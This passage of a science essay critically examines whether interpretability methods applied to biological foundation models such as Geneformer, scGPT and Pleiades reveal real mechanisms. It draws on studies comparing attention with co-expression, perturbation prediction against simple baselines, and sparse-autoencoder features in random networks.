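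Other blood tests for Alzheimer's are much further along. In 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared PrecivityAD2, which measures forms of the proteins amyloid and tau. WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) reports that it detects the amyloid plaques associated with the disease with more than 90% accuracy, comparable to spinal fluid tests and brain scans. WashU is not a neutral source either, since its researchers invented the technology and co-founded the company that sells the test, but an outside regulator had to examine the evidence before clearing it.

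A new test would therefore have to add diagnostic information to the protein measurements. Prima Mente could fix the 11 measurements and their weights now, then test them on blood from several hundred new people. All the samples would be handled the same way, and the laboratory would not be told who had Alzheimer's. Measuring p-tau217 in the same blood would show whether adding fragment length improves the diagnosis.

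## When an explanation of a model is not a finding about the world

Goodfire's account of how Pleiades detects Alzheimer's could be correct even if the length of DNA fragments turned out to be unrelated to the disease. Posner and colleagues think this gap between explaining a model and explaining the world limits the whole approach. Interpretability methods explain a model after it has been trained, and ordinary training rewards only good predictions. If a model predicts well without representing the mechanism behind its data, even a perfect interpretability method will not find that mechanism in the model.

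They define a mechanism as a set of entities together with the activities that change them, such as a biochemical pathway, and they expect a real one to explain many different observations. They accept that protein models have yielded recognisable concepts, but they cite as counterexamples the transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law and two models of gene activity, Geneformer and scGPT. The gene models are the more important example, because Liu and colleagues obtained a Newtonian version of the orbit model by changing the training, which makes that case weaker support than they suggest.

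### Reading gene regulation from attention

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on RNA measurements from millions of single cells, which show roughly how active each gene is in each cell. A high attention weight between two genes might mean that one regulates the other, and the developers of both models present inferring gene networks from attention as a key use. But two genes can also be active in the same cells, or co-expressed, because a third gene controls both. A model could use co-expression to make good predictions without learning which genes regulate which.

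*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined this with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. The main data came from an experiment that used CRISPR to turn down 2,024 genes, one at a time, in K562, a human leukaemia cell line. For each turned-down gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention weights and checked whether those whose activity had changed ranked near the top. The table gives the AUROC for this ranking and for simpler ones, in K562 and in RPE1, a retinal cell line.

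| Ranking based on | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much each gene's activity varies between cells | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Each gene's variance, average activity and share of zero readings | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three numbers | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A gene's variance doesn't depend on which other gene the experimenters turned down, so ranking genes by variance gives the same order every time. This ranking probably works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Attention does worse than the ranking and adds practically nothing to it, even though the K562 comparison covers 559,720 pairs of genes.

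Kendiukhov also compared each gene that responded with five unresponsive genes of similar activity and variance. Attention's score fell to 0.61 in K562 and 0.57 in RPE1. Both scores are slightly better than chance, but adding attention still did not improve a prediction based on the three simple numbers.

The title's claim that attention captures co-expression has weaker support. Attention and correlation score the same in K562 cells, but two rankings can score equally while favouring different genes. Attention did better than correlation in RPE1 cells and worse (0.55 against 0.65) in an experiment that increased gene activity instead of reducing it. The data show less clearly what attention represents than that it is a poor guide to which genes will respond.

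Attention does contain some known biology. It picks out known pairs of regulators and targets with an AUROC of 0.75 in a late layer, and proteins known to interact with an AUROC of 0.64 in the first layer. It is unclear how much of the match with known regulators is specific to the pairs. Kendiukhov reports in one analysis that 76% of it disappeared after correcting for the genes' general activity, but writes in another passage that 97% survived.

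Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched known regulation and switched off the top 50. The AUROC fell only from 0.704 to 0.701. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads make no causal contribution to the predictions.

This conclusion may not follow. The starting value of 0.704 is also the score of the attention weights in layer 13. If the scores after removal also came from that layer, removing heads in later layers could not have changed them, because a transformer computes its layers in order. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same. The heads that best match known regulation tend to be in late layers, so removing them might have little effect for the same reason.

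Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no positive control, meaning a case in which the same tests recover causal regulation known to exist. Turning down one gene also affects others indirectly, through a chain of regulators, so even a perfect map of direct regulation might not score highly. Geneformer could also store regulatory information outside its attention weights. The networks drawn from attention reach level 3 as partial rediscoveries, because they match existing databases. The claim that they show which genes control others does not reach level 4.

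### Predictions that simple sums can match

A model that represents gene regulation should be able to predict the effects of changing a gene. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep-learning models. One test used data from an experiment that had increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects for the remaining pairs.

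The main baseline simply adds the two separate effects:

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

Here $y_0$ is a gene's activity in untreated cells on a log scale, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after each change alone. If the values are 5, 7 and 6, the prediction for both changes together is 8. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, in which the joint effect of changing two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Knowledge of a mechanism should help most with these cases. The researchers found 5,035 interactions in the data, but no model identified them better than a second baseline, which predicts no change from untreated cells. For most genes, scGPT made the same prediction whichever pair the scientists had changed.

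Geneformer's failure is less informative than scGPT's, because its developers did not design it for this task and the researchers had to add a linear model to turn its output into gene activity. In another test, on genes the models had not seen perturbed, no deep-learning model consistently made better predictions than simply using the average response in the training data.

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. It examined three foundation models connected to the same prediction module. The combined models accurately predicted the effect of turning down the gene *RPL6*, but not the effect of turning down *SNAPC5*, which was unlike anything in the training data. Accuracy depended on how closely a new effect resembled those in the training data. A simple baseline can exploit the same resemblance,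 so a predictor can score well on average without modeling how genes regulate each other.

### Do later models do better?

Some foundation models do help predict how cells respond to perturbations. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models, mostly on a dataset with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. To predict the effect of turning a gene down, they averaged the effects for genes to which the foundation model gave similar embeddings. In K562 cells, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between guessing the average response and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

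That is a large improvement, but the best embeddings came from what biologists had already recorded, which matters to anyone hoping to extract new biology from them. All of the top ten used sources such as databases of protein interactions, functional labels and written descriptions of genes. scGPT, which learned from gene activity, clearly beat a simple statistical summary of untreated cells, while Geneformer ranked below the average response. Cole and colleagues work for GenBio AI, which develops some of the models they tested, but this ranking hardly favours the company.

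The earlier tie between deep-learning models and simple baselines came partly from the choice of measure. Many perturbations cause some of the same changes, so a model can score well by predicting an average response. *AI for Biologists* reports that several deep-learning models beat simple baselines when the bottom of the scale is set by an uninformative prediction and the top by a positive control.

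*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared models using 24 measures on 25 datasets. PerturbNet, which is not a large foundation model, was the best at identifying which genes change. Foundation models tended to predict responses too close to the average and to underestimate the response when two changes reinforce each other. No method worked consistently on new cell types.

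Predicting effects is also different from identifying causes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test in which models were given a cell's response and had to identify which gene had been changed. scGPT and two other models designed to predict responses performed close to chance. A model that represented the regulatory mechanism should have had some success at both tasks.

### Interpretable features in random networks

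An extracted feature can also mislead because the model never learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. Another language model described a sample of the features, and the researchers tested how well its descriptions identified the words that activated them. The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

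A network with random weights responds consistently to the word "river", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "river" even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers, a difference that the usual scores did not reflect.

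The control is to run the same autoencoder and labelling procedure on a randomised copy of the model and see which kinds of features appear only after training. Simon and Zou's protein features passed this test. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which trained networks yielded far more meaningful features than random ones. The problem does not affect every model equally, so researchers have to check each one. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a similar control in its study of scGPT, with one fully random version and another in which only the prediction module is untrained.

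Testing a randomised model does not show whether the autoencoder has found the right features. To check this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

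On real language models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. One of these versions could still learn a lot, because its directions could move by up to 37 degrees during training in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Still, high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

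### Different explanations from equally accurate models

Suppose genes A and B are always equally active in ordinary cells, and a third gene, C, is twice as active as either. Write $a$ and $b$ for the activity of A and B. Three models predict C perfectly:

$$\hat c=2a,\qquad \hat c=2b,\qquad \hat c=a+b$$

With $a=b=3$, each model gives 6. An attribution method would show that C depends on A in one model, on B in another, and on both in the last. All three explanations would be faithful to their models, but at most one of the models can be right about the cell. Switching off A while B stays at 3 changes the predictions to 0, 6 and 3.

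Something similar happened with Cranmer and colleagues' charged particles, where only one of two about equally accurate networks had messages that matched the force.

The obvious control is to train several models from different random starting points and keep only what recurs, which may be more general than a single feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that individual features differ between autoencoders while the set of directions they span together stays much the same. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and list representations shared across different models among the regularities that such a theory should explain.

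Agreement between models is useful but can come from a bias they share. In the example with three genes, a training method that penalises the sum of squared weights always produces $a+b$, because $1^2+1^2$ is less than $2^2$. A hundred runs would agree, and all would be wrong if A alone controls C. Researchers should therefore vary the model type and the data as well as the starting point. To choose among the remaining explanations, they need an experiment for which the models make different predictions, such as switching off A.

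### Replies to the objection

One reply to Posner and colleagues is the reasoning behind Goodfire's "hypothesis triage", that a wrong explanation does little harm if somebody tests it outside the model. This reply is good where tests are quick, as when Avsec and colleagues edited DNA in cells, but weaker in medicine, where a test may need hundreds of patients and several years.

The value of a model's leads also depends on what other methods would suggest. A laboratory looking for genes likely to respond in K562 cells would do better to pick the most variable genes than to follow Geneformer's attention, and variance is very easy to calculate. But variance doesn't indicate which gene controls which, so attention could still be useful if the gene pairs it suggests held up more often than those suggested by correlation.

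Another reply, which Cole and colleagues make for models of cells, is that a model is unlikely to predict accurately in many different conditions without having learned something real. This seems right in principle, but the conditions have to be ones in which a wrong mechanism would give wrong predictions. The three equations for gene C agree in every ordinary cell, so measuring more ordinary cells would not show which equation is right. The single-cell models do not yet pass such a test reliably, since they predict poorly for unfamiliar responses and new cell types. Even if a model did pass, the interpretability method might fail to identify the mechanism it had learned.

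Posner and colleagues propose changing the training so that models have to organise what they learn into reusable mechanisms. They describe early systems that choose which mechanism applies to which object, but one of the main examples handles only interactions between pairs and does not yet scale. No system combines all the parts they want, and they concede that larger predictive models might develop some of these properties without special training.

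Some evidence from cells suggests that the training data matter. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues obtained their best predictions from a linear model that had first learned from perturbations in another cell line. Learning from large collections of ordinary cells gave only a small benefit over random embeddings. *scDEBART* instead trains a model to predict how much each gene's activity changes, rather than how active the gene is. Changing the training data or the prediction target could improve predictions without producing a mechanism that anyone can read, so researchers would still have to examine the model's internals and test what they found.

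### Evidence that connects the model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people worry too much about models being black boxes. She says the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the two. Doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they do not know how it works. A network trained to guess people's sexual orientation from their faces lacks such evidence of a link between the two.

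On this view, biologists learn more about cells by comparing the map of Geneformer's attention with the CRISPR experiments, and would not learn more from a better map alone. This seems right, but examining the model's internals can still help, because researchers cannot look for evidence about a pattern until they know what the pattern is. The melanoma case is easy partly because doctors already knew what to look at.

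*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes five principles for moving from an observation inside a network to a claim about a mechanism, plus a preliminary one about measurement. The table applies them to attention in single-cell models, using Kendiukhov's results.

| Principle | Application to single-cell models |
|---|---|
| Check how far the result depends on the measurement | As scGPT receives more cells, its match with known regulation gets worse on one measure and better on another |
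| Treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis | Regulation may be stored outside the attention weights |
| Separate information that is present from information the model uses | Some heads match known regulation, but the removal tests do not settle whether predictions depend on them |
| Separate having an effect from having a particular role | A head that affects predictions might only pick out variable genes |
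| Find out how the parts depend on each other | Removing single parts is not enough, since others may compensate |
| Look for what stays the same elsewhere, then reconsider the earlier steps | Attention beats correlation in RPE1 but not in K562 |

The principle about roles draws on an experiment with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of the brain disrupts their song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed other regions that produce the song, so its effect was not a reliable guide to what the silenced region does. Removing a feature from a network can mislead in the same way, by disturbing other parts of the network.

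A mechanism that satisfies every principle is still a hypothesis about cells, and researchers have to test its predictions outside the model. A useful test for Geneformer would look at pairs of genes that attention links strongly, even though their activity is only weakly correlated and neither gene's activity varies much. If turning down one gene changed the other more often than in similar pairs without a strong link, attention would contain information about regulation that correlation and variability don't.
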